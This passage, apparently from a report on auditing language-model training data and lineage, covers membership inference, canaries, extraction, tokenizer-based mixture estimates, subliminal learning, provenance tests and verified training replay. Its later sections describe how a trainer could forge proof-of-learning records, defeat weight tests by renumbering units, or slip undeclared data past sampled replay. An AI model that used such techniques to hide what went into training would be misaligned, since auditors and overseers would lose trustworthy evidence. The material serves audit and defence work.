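The calculation above assumed that the examiner knew the test's rate of false alarms. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that for a large commercial model nobody can know it. Suppose the author of a text wants to convince a judge that a developer used it. The author has to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had not. In their notation, the quantity that matters is

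FPR = Pr[ the test flags x | the model trained on the same data without x ]

where FPR stands for false-positive rate and the probability runs over repeated training of the model. Measuring it would mean training the model again without the text, probably many times. Outsiders don't have the rest of the data or the training procedure, and even with both they could not afford it.

Researchers have tried to get around this by running the test on texts the model cannot have trained on, such as articles published after the developer finished collecting its data. Newer articles differ in other ways, so a low false alarm rate on them is weak evidence of a low rate on older ones. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this difference. But official cutoff dates are often imprecise, and a developer may have collected a particular source long before the cutoff, so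 that articles from just before it were never in the data either. The method also gives an author no information about texts from years earlier.

Another proposal is to test whether a model trained on a published text by comparing its predictions on that text with its predictions on unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that the final version of an article usually differs in quality from its drafts, and that publication itself changes what else is on the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that trained on Wikipedia but never on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" far better than "Leo Osborne", because other people have written so much about Harry Potter. Comparing the two versions would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the books.

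Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that false alarms are also more common for texts that closely resemble the training data. They describe a court case in which an auditor accuses a company of using sensitive data, and the company discredits the auditor by showing how often the test fails on similar records. Such false alarms would be a serious problem with patient letters, which follow the same few formats.

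I think the argument is convincing for pretraining but weaker for the company's own fine-tuning. The examiner has the base model and the company's several thousand sample letters, and repeating the fine-tuning takes little compute. To check whether the company left a suspicious letter off its list, the examiner could fine-tune the base model 100 times on the listed letters alone, using the company's settings, and compare each copy's loss on that letter with the finished assistant's. If the assistant's loss is far lower than every copy's, the list is probably incomplete. The base model's own training data affects the assistant and the copies alike, so its effect largely cancels out. A company could still cheat by misreporting its settings.

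### Evidence that can prove use

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of evidence, and the simplest is a random marker. Before publishing an article, a news site picks a string at random from a large set of equally likely ones and hides it in the page's code, where web crawlers will collect it but people won't read or quote it. Later, the site measures the model's loss on every string in the set and ranks them. If the developer didn't train on the article, the model has no reason to favour the string that the site happened to pick. The chance that it lands among the k lowest losses is therefore at most

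FPR ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible strings. With 1,000 possible strings, a chosen string among the ten lowest losses gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and nobody has to retrain anything. But the site must have inserted the marker before the developer collected the data, so the method can't help with older texts that contain none.

Watermarks work on a similar principle. Software uses a random key to split the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one list when it generates text. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference, which a statistical test can detect. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which detection succeeded when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. In a pretraining mix the size of Olmo 3's, 5% would be about 300 billion tokens, so the method seems better suited to fine-tuning data.

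The remaining exception is extraction, which needs no preparation. It means getting a model to reproduce a text from its training data word for word. An examiner might give the base model the opening of a discharge letter and see whether it produces the next 50 tokens exactly. A model that had never trained on the letter could continue it in an enormous number of plausible ways, so an exact match is very unlikely to be chance. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This estimate assumes that the continuations are about equally likely, and nobody can count them exactly.

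A model's ability to complete a passage is evidence that it was trained on that passage only if the passage is long and unusual. Any model can complete "1 2 3 4", and most could finish a letter's closing paragraph about whom to call with questions. A match also doesn't show where the developer got the text. A model that reproduces a letter might have learned it from a newspaper that quoted it.

Extraction often fails even when the text was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues tried it on the 713 training texts that their test had correctly identified, giving the model the first 50 tokens of each and computing the probability that it would produce the next 50. The model would produce even the easiest passage only about once in 100,000 attempts, so an examiner would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it once. They found no link between how easily a text could be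 detected and how easily it could be extracted. The model was small and was trained on only one pass through its data, and models are more likely to memorise a text that appears many times.

### Estimating the mixture from the tokenizer

An examiner may care more about the overall make-up of the data, such as how much of it was code, than about any single text. The examiner can estimate this make-up from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers often publish the tokenizer even for closed models, so that customers can work out what their requests will cost.

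Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in its training text into a new token. It repeats this step thousands of times. The published list of merges is in order, so each entry identifies the most frequent pair at that point. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) uses this order to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in the tokenizer's training text.

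Suppose that the letters "t" and "h" make up 9 of every 1,000 pairs in English text and 1 in code, while a semicolon followed by a line break makes up none in English and 6 in code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been the more frequent one overall. With c as the share of code, 6c ≥ 9(1 − c) + c, so code made up at least 64% of the text. In general, for every merge m and every competing pair p,

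Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(p)

where αᵢ is the unknown share of category i and cᵢ counts how often the pair occurs in a sample of that category after all earlier merges. Thousands of these inequalities together leave little room for the shares. The samples never match the original data perfectly, so some inequalities conflict, and the method looks for the shares that violate them least.

Hayase and colleagues first tested this on tokenizers that they had trained on known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was over one point, since these share most of their vocabulary. They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers:

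| Tokenizer | Estimated training text | What the developer had disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English; 15.4% books | English web pages; some books found among them |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code | Text and code, without shares |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% languages other than English | More multilingual than earlier models |
| Llama | 23.1% books | 4.5% books in the model's own training data |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% code; 17.4% books | Very little |

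The Llama result shows the method's main weakness, which is that a tokenizer may not be trained on the same data as its model. Hayase and colleagues suspect this happened at Meta, in which case the estimate is accurate for the tokenizer but not for Llama. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list are copied from GPT-3.5's, so they reflect OpenAI's data. An examiner would have to rule out such copying before using the estimate. A copied tokenizer also isn't enough to show that one model descends from another.

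If the developer trained the tokenizer on its own data, the estimate is still useful because the EU form does not require proportions. The estimate would probably not reveal a small share of patient letters, which look too much like other English text.

### Finding similar data from the weights

When a developer has published a model both before and after fine-tuning, the difference between the two sets of weights holds information about the fine-tuning data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used it to pick likely training texts from a large public collection. For each candidate text x, they computed the direction in which a training step on x would push the weights of the original model. Writing this push as g(x), the original weights as θ₀ and the final weights as θ_f, they looked for the set of texts B with the largest value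 of

Σ g(x) · (θ_f − θ₀), summed over the texts in B

The method was meant to find texts that would together push the original model towards the final one. It added texts one at a time, because taking the best individual matches gave many near-copies of the same text. It also used the final model to label the candidates.

The researchers tested the selected texts by fine-tuning the original model on them and comparing the result with the model trained on the real data. In one experiment, the model had to sort news stories into four topics, and the training texts were selected from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. It got about 65% right after training on 1,000 randomly chosen passages, 80% after training on the selected passages, and 88% after training on the real data. In two other classification tasks, the selected texts also beat random ones but remained 17 and 28 points behind the real data.

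In another experiment, Morris and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary web text, using perplexity, for which lower is better. Perplexity was 3.3 for models trained on random texts, 2.3 for those trained on selected texts, and 2.0 for those trained on the real data. However, the selected texts themselves were hardly any closer to the real data than the random ones were. The method had found a good substitute for the training data, but an auditor should not mistake it for the data itself.

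The method did better when the researchers mixed the real fine-tuning texts into the candidates, and improved as the share of real texts rose. An auditor who suspects that a developer used a particular public dataset might be able to find it this way. But the method needs the weights from before the training in question, so it can't recover pretraining data, where the medical records in the company's base model would most likely be.

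### Presence and absence

All of these methods are better at showing that a text was in the training data than that it wasn't. If the base model reproduces a long, unusual passage from a real patient's letter, the claim that no medical records were used to train it is almost certainly false. If the model fails to reproduce any of 10,000 letters, the claim may still be false, since most of the training texts in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues were practically impossible to extract.

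Negative results from membership inference are just as weak. In the example with 10,000 letters, the test misses 80 of the 100 that the developer used and correctly leaves 9,801 others unflagged. A letter that the test doesn't flag has a 0.8% chance of having been in the training data, compared with 1% before the test. A better test would lower that chance further, but texts from early in training would remain the hardest to detect. The examiner can also test only the letters they have, while the company's claim covers every medical record in the world.

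Dates offer one of the few ways to prove that a document was not in a model's training data. A document written after the maker published the base model's weights cannot have been used to train them, and a fingerprint of the downloaded file can show that the weights haven't changed since. For an older document, the examiner needs a complete training record and a way to connect it to the weights.

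## Testing which earlier model a model was built from

Suppose the short report on the base model also says that its maker trained it from scratch. If the maker actually started from another developer's model, some of the missing training records may exist under that model's name, and that model's licence and defects would matter to the company too. An examiner can test claims about a model's lineage with little more than the finished models, and some of these tests make far fewer errors than membership inference.

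### What a model inherits

Licence terms often follow a model into whatever people build from it. Meta, for example, requires products that use its models to carry the words "Built with Meta Llama 3" (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*). Defects can carry over too, so an organisation that finds a security or privacy problem in one model has to work out which of its other models derive from it (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*). Some buyers also care who made the earlier model. Cursor, which makes coding software, told two US congressional committees that it might phase out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*).

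A model can also pick up behaviour from another model's outputs even when nothing in those outputs hints at it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They gave a teacher model a system prompt saying, for example, that it loved wolves, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student was a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt. They then asked the student about its favourite animal.

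Before this training, 8.9% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, mentioned a wolf. Afterwards, up to 50.4% did. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) offers a partial explanation from experiments on a model that also handles images. Training on the numbers shifted the students' internal states in roughly the same direction as the instruction shifts the teacher's, and about a quarter as far.

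The effect depends on the set-up. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. The 50.4% came from a rank of 32, while a rank of 2 gave 1.0% and a rank of 256 gave 22.0%. When the student's instructions named Qwen during training but ChatGPT during the test, the rank-32 figure fell to 19.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it was a fragile artefact of LoRA. That seems too strong, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect after training all the weights of a small research model.

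Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. They explained that a training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that a shared start is necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this on thousands of students, mostly versions of Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights. They compared each student with controls that had trained on numbers from an unmodified model:

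| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

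Strong transfer therefore seems to need a closely related model, but weak transfer does not. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. All these experiments tested harmless preferences in small models, so they are weak evidence about whether a tendency to invent drug doses would transfer the same way.

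Still, an auditor can't clear machine-written training data just by reading it. If the company's staff had used a model related to the base model to draft the sample letters, the assistant might pick up a bad habit from that model through letters that look normal. The auditor would need to know which model wrote the letters and how it is related to the base model.

### Comparing outputs

Nikolić and colleagues' test only requires sending prompts to the models, so it also works on closed ones. It relies on the assumption that a derived model answers more like its parent than unrelated models do. An examiner who suspects that model g derives from model f would take these steps:

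1. Choose T short random prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost any model continues it with "be".
2. Give every prompt to both models and record the first token of each answer.
3. Compute the share of prompts on which the two tokens match: μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)], where 1[…] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. Do the same for g and each of several control models, which have similar abilities to f but are certainly not ancestors of g. This gives the shares μ₁, μ₂ and so on.
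5. Test whether μ is higher than every one of these by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the examiner uses 1,000 prompts and ten controls. The base model matches the suspected parent on 340 prompts and the closest control on 290. The usual test for comparing two shares divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (0.34 − 0.29) / √(2 × 0.315 × 0.685 / 1000) ≈ 2.4

Here 0.315 is the average of the two shares. The p-value is about 0.008, so a gap this large would appear by chance about 0.8% of the time if the suspected parent were no closer to the base model than the control is. Running ten comparisons makes a chance result more likely, so the thresholds are stricter than the usual 0.05 for all but the largest p-value. The smallest of the ten p-values must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. If the other nine controls match on 280 prompts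 or fewer, every comparison passes, and the test identifies f as the parent.

Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on over 600 models from Hugging Face with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent-child pairs. On the larger of their two collections, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of pairs found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of identified parents that were correct from 95% to 92%, because the test began to detect similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more, and with only four random controls on that collection, fewer than 10% of the identified parents were correct. The test was most reliable when the researchers specified a suspected parent in advance, and almost every positive result was then correct.

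The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for similarities that arise because two developers used similar data. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two independent medical diagnosis models, which may answer alike because they work in the same narrow field. Kuditipudi and colleagues found independently trained models that behaved more alike than some pairs in which one model was built from the other. The examiner of the letter-writing assistant should therefore test the general base model before the assistant, because fine-tuning on medical letters may make the assistant resemble other medical models.

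*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that two models share. It uses multiple-choice questions on which the suspected parent reliably gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives, and counts how often the model being tested gives the same wrong answer. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with the original 39 times and an unrelated model agreed 10 times. On 40 random questions, the fine-tuned version agreed 32 times and the unrelated model 21 times. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs with a false alarm rate of 1%.

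All these output tests get weaker as a developer trains the derived model further. Nikolić and colleagues expect to miss heavily modified models, and both groups assume that the developer is not trying to evade detection. A developer who knew the questions in advance could train the model to answer them differently.

### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by looking for traces of the order in which a developer used it. Models memorize texts from late in training slightly better than those from early on, and models derived from them inherit this pattern. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so if a second developer trained on the same texts in a different order, the resulting model would not memorize texts from late in the first developer's shuffle any better than the others.

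To run the test, the examiner takes a sample of the parent's training texts, records each one's position tᵢ in the training order, and measures how probable the suspected child finds it. The test statistic is the correlation between the ranks of the two:

ρ( log P(xᵢ), tᵢ )

The correlation was typically between 0.001 and 0.1 even when a model was tested on its own training data, so the examiner needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 is only about one standard error from zero over 10,000 texts and could easily be due to chance, but over a million texts it is about ten standard errors from zero, which chance can't plausibly explain. Subtracting the log probabilities that an unrelated model gives to the same texts removed some of the noise and cut the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

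Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the Pythia models that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse at predicting the original training data, so fine-tuning had made them harder to detect only by damaging them. The test also gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ for an OLMo model pretrained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, although this took 256 million tokens of queries.

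The examiner can run this test only with the parent's training data in the order used in training. The developers of OLMo and Pythia have published theirs, so the examiner could check whether the base model derives from either. Only Meta could run the test for Llama, and only Alibaba could run it for Qwen. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could release the order of just part of their data, such as the Wikipedia articles, which would probably reveal few trade secrets.

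The test also found an apparent error in the public record of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. According to its documentation, the model was trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that its developers had used the version with duplicates. Tang and colleagues found a similar mistake in a related set of Pythia models, which were supposed to have different starting weights but did not. Researchers use the Pythia models to study training because they are so well documented. An auditor should therefore check even a detailed public record where a test exists.

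### Comparing weights

When both models' weights are available, comparing them can give stronger evidence. Each layer of a language model contains many units, which start with random weights. Swapping two units along with their connections does not change the model's answers, so their numbering is arbitrary. If two models started separately, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than to resemble unit 530, but if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, its unit 17 will usually still resemble the original's.

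*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models were trained independently. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether paired units have the same number in both models. If the models started independently, the pairing is random, so the test gives an exact p-value whatever data either developer used. Among 21 models with Llama 2's architecture, it found all 69 related pairs. One of these models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

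A developer could defeat this test by renumbering the units after fine-tuning, which would leave the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first lines up the units by how they respond to the same inputs. Its results are not exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on 141 independent pairs and were close to zero for every related pair, even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. This test also works on models with different architectures, including pruned models, which developers make by removing parts of a larger model. It matched each layer of Meta's smaller Llama 3.2 models to the layer of Llama 3.1-8B it was made from.

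Neither weight test can detect distillation. A student that starts from its own random weights counts as independent, even if all of its training data came from the teacher. Comparing outputs might reveal the resemblance, since the student learns to answer like the teacher, but the examiner would then have trouble distinguishing distillation from shared data. The weight tests also do not show which of two related models came first, or whether both derive from a third. The examiner needs release dates or other records to determine that.

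### Pangu and Composer

On 4 July 2025, someone using the name HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model showed "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). TMTPost (2025) reported that the paper found a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters, the weights that control which earlier tokens a model draws on. It also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

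Huawei replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The company said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI's paper later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained.

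The exchange settled very little. The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, as Huawei more or less admits, but developers can reuse code and still train their own weights. The correlation does concern the weights, but 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing how high unrelated models score. If most models of similar design reach 0.9, the figure is worthless as evidence. Huawei had an interest in denying the claim, and the accuser was anonymous. Since both companies had released their weights, anyone with enough computing power could have run Zhu and colleagues' second test, which does not require the models to share an architecture.

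Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was based on another company's model. Within hours, a developer called Fynn posted a model identifier he had seen in responses from Cursor's servers, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. The identifier pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery.

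Cursor then confirmed it. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", and Moonshot said that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement. The identifier alone was weaker evidence than it looked, because someone had typed it into a system and it could have been out of date or wrong. The two developers' statements settled the matter, since neither had much reason to lie about a licensed use.

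If Cursor had denied Composer 2's connection to Kimi, outsiders might have struggled to prove it. Customers use Composer 2 through Cursor's service, so they could compare its outputs with Kimi's but not its weights. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor therefore used roughly three times as much computing power for further training as Moonshot used for the base. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor says that 85% of its computing power went into additional training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Computing power is not directly comparable with tokens, but this is probably far more additional training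 than Llemma had.

### What the examiner could write

The examiner of the letter-writing assistant first has to check the company's claim that it built the assistant from the base model. This should be easy, because the examiner has both sets of weights and the two models have the same architecture. Zhu and colleagues' first test should give a tiny p-value.

The maker's claim to have trained the base model from scratch is harder to check. The examiner could compare the base model's weights with those of, say, 40 open-weight models that came out before it. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag at least one of 40 unrelated models about a third of the time, if the errors were independent. The examiner should therefore require a p-value below 0.05/40, or about 0.001. For related models, comparing weights usually gives a p-value well below that threshold, but comparing outputs may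 not.

Suppose one candidate, released a year before the base model, gives a p-value of 10⁻²⁰. The examiner could report that the two models did not start from independent random weights, so the base model derives from the earlier model or shares an ancestor with it, which contradicts the maker's claim. The company would have to check the earlier model's licence, and the examiner could look up its known defects and whatever its developer published about its training data. Everything the maker did afterwards would remain undocumented.

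If none of the 40 gives a significant result, the examiner could write that the base model shows no sign of sharing starting weights with any of the listed models, and attach the list. The certificate should not state that the maker trained the model from scratch, because the real parent might be an unreleased model, or the maker might have trained on another model's outputs, which a weight test would not detect.

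An inconclusive result is most likely when the suspected parent is a closed model. Suppose the base model's answers resemble those of a commercial chatbot more than those of any control, with a p-value of 0.02. That would be significant if the examiner had suspected this chatbot from the start, but not if it was one of 40 candidates. Even with a much smaller p-value, the resemblance could come from shared training data or distillation. The examiner could report the resemblance and these possible explanations, and state that the evidence did not show whether the model was built from the chatbot. This would be a scope limitation, meaning that the auditor could not obtain evidence they needed. The maker might be able to remove it by showing the examiner early checkpoints and the training logs that connect them to the released weights.

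## Verifying a training run from a recorded checkpoint

Early checkpoints and training logs help an examiner only if the examiner can check them, since a developer could easily fabricate a plausible log. In the usual approach, the developer commits to the record before knowing which parts the examiner will test, and the examiner then repeats some of the training.

### Committing and replaying

The trainer fixes the record with hashes. A hash is the kind of file fingerprint that a bill of materials can list. Changing one character in a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. A trainer can therefore publish the hash of a dataset while keeping the dataset private, and cannot swap the dataset later without the examiner noticing. The check then goes roughly like this:

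1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the data, the code, the settings and the starting weights.
2. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and publishes its hash. Each checkpoint includes the optimizer state, the running averages that the program uses to decide how far to move each weight next.
3. After training, the examiner picks some segments at random, a segment being the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints, and the trainer hands over the files for those.
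4. The examiner loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, runs the recorded code on the recorded data, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.
5. The examiner confirms that the last checkpoint has the same hash as the released model.

The order of the steps matters because a trainer who knew in advance which segments would be checked could run only those honestly. If a maker kept its checkpoints but never published their hashes, an examiner could still replay segments but would have no proof that the files date from the original run.

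### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed this scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for a narrower purpose. They wanted the person who trained a model to be able to prove it, so that a thief could not claim the work. They define a forgery as a record that passes the check but takes less computation to produce than honest training.

Researchers soon found ways to forge these records. Because chips round differently, the examiner has to accept weights that are close to the recorded ones, and a forger only has to get that close. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes a forger who makes up the intermediate checkpoints and then slightly alters training examples until a training step on them seems to lead from one made-up checkpoint to the next. The resulting record can pass the check with far fewer steps than the real training took.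 *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) questions one version of this attack, in which the forger trains honestly for a few steps and then jumps to the stolen weights in a single step, because its inventors gave no evidence that it works. The paper still concludes that the scheme is less secure than previously thought.

The examiner of the letter-writing assistant must also consider that a maker that used patient records may have done all the computation it claims, but on different data from what it reported. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol by which a trainer can convince a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. The paper describes a way for trainers to commit to the random seed in advance, so that they can't try many seeds and keep a convenient one.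 It also uses the fact that a model briefly predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. If the trainer says that a segment of training used certain texts, the next checkpoint should predict those texts unusually well.

Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research. The bump is good evidence that the declared texts were used in training, but it provides little evidence about undeclared ones. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) compared methods and found that this one could not reliably detect extra data that a trainer had added to an otherwise honest run.

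### How many segments to replay

Replaying every segment means repeating the whole training run, so an examiner normally takes a sample. If the trainer falsified m of N segments and the examiner replays n at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is approximately

P ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. Suppose the trainer altered 50 of 10,000 segments. Replaying 100 of them finds an altered one about 39% of the time, and the examiner would need to replay about 600 for a 95% chance. If the trainer altered only one segment, the chance is simply n/N, and 95% requires about 9,500 replays, which is almost the whole run.

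That last case is realistic. If a mix the size of Olmo 3's, about 6 trillion tokens, is divided into 10,000 segments, each segment has 600 million tokens, which could hold a million patient letters of 500 tokens each. Donaghy and colleagues also point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

If the trainer instead spread the letters evenly over the run, every segment would be false, and the examiner would need to replay only one. But the letters would make up less than 0.01% of each segment, so an examiner who accepts close matches might mistake their effect for rounding error, while an exact comparison would catch it.

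### Exact replay: Open-1B

Donaghy and colleagues made an exact comparison possible for a whole pretraining run. Their model, Open-1B, has 1.6 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens of public data. Its training software adds numbers in the same fixed order on every kind of chip. Some chips can multiply and add in one operation that rounds once, while others round twice, so the software always rounds twice. It treats extremely small numbers as zero on every chip because Apple's graphics processors do. It also calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position, since the built-in generators on different chips produce different numbers from the same seed.

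The auditor also has to load the data in the same order. In ordinary training software, the order depends on how many processors share the work, so an auditor with one machine could not rebuild the batches. For Open-1B, the seed and the list of data files determine a single sequence of text, which the software cuts into windows of 4,097 tokens. The number of processors only affects which processor loads each window.

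The developers released the dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash of the training state at every step. To check a step, an auditor's machine works through the batches that 48 graphics processors handled at once, adds up the results in the same order, updates the weights and compares hashes. The hashes must match exactly, so a forger has no tolerance to exploit. Failures interrupted the run, which took seven stretches to complete, and after each restart the developers compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones.

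All this made training much slower. On six machines, Open-1B's software processed about 217,000 tokens per second, against 1,136,000 for a well-optimised version in PyTorch, the standard toolkit. Donaghy and colleagues report this as a slowdown of about five times, but neither figure includes the time spent hashing. Hashing at every step, as in the actual run, cut the speed to 169,000 tokens per second, nearly seven times slower than PyTorch. They expect to remove most of the time spent hashing by moving it onto the graphics processors. Partly because of the slow speed, they trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a standard set of tests, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

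At the measured speed, one of the processors that trained the model would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about two and a half years to replay the run. An auditor who wants to check a step halfway between two checkpoints presumably has to replay the 50 steps before it, which takes half a day. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many people each check a part. The run has about 810 segments of 100 steps, so 810 volunteers with one such processor each could cover it in roughly a day if they divided up the segments and reported honestly.

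A complete replay would show that the declared data and code produced the weights, but the data could still contain something harmful. Donaghy and colleagues make the same point about biases, which an audit can trace but not remove. The auditor also depends on the company that trained the model, because exact replay relies on Gensyn's proprietary library.

### Fingerprints at every update: Training Witnesses

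Saving checkpoints often takes a lot of storage. Each Open-1B checkpoint stores ten bytes per weight, mostly optimizer state, for a total of about 16 gigabytes per checkpoint and 13 terabytes for the run. A model with 32 billion weights would need about 20 times as much for the same number of checkpoints. Liu and Sharma avoid most of this storage by recording a short summary of the weights after every update and replaying a few updates while training continues.

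Their program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table of random numbers and hashes the result. It also hashes the optimizer state and the batch of data. Each entry in the record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. The program records the result of each update, then uses a hash of the record so far to decide whether to replay that update. It replays 1% of updates. A trainer can't know in advance which updates the program will pick. The trainer also can't keep restarting until the program picks harmless ones, because an abandoned run counts as a failure.

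Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. Training the largest on two graphics processors took at most 19% longer and used 11% more memory. This overhead is much smaller than Open-1B's, but nobody has shown that it stays this low for models the size of the larger Olmo 3.

An altered update has about a 1% chance of being among those replayed, so if a trainer falsifies k updates, the chance that the program replays at least one is

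1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detection is about 40% for 50 altered updates and about 95% for 300. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any amount of tampered data that would matter in practice, but in their tests they spread the tampering evenly over the run. A trainer who put all the undeclared text into a single update would probably escape detection. It is less clear whether one update could teach a model much that survives the rest of training.

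Some changes to the weights also leave the summary exactly the same. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change can't be confined to a few weights. If the narrow table has 20 columns, for example, the change must alter at least 21 weights in every row it touches. However, the replay can then catch it only by comparing one randomly chosen weight from the whole model, so the proven chance of catching a small hidden change is close to zero. Liu and Sharma rely here on an experiment in which they tried to make a model with 100 million weights answer differently on chosen texts without changing its summary. Every attempt they report was detectable from the summary. Failed attacks by outsiders would be stronger evidence, since proof-of-learning also looked sound until other researchers tried to forge it.

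The record is most useful to an auditor as evidence that a text was absent from the training data. The program stores a hash of every overlapping window of tokens in that data, so the examiner can hash a passage from a discharge letter and look for a match. If there is none, and the trainer made no undeclared updates, the model did not train on that passage. Neither membership inference nor extraction can establish this. If the weights are open but the training data is private, a customer can still check that a set of test questions was not in it. But the search finds only exact matches, so it might miss a letter with the patient's name removed from every line. The examiner can also search only for letters they have.

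Because the trainer controls the computer, the examiner must also trust the recording program. Liu and Sharma deliberately scramble part of its code and assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour. They describe a stricter version that replaces this assumption with a cryptographic proof, but they use the scrambled program because it is faster.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove to a verifier that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. It could suit a model developer that is willing to be audited but not to show anyone its data or weights.

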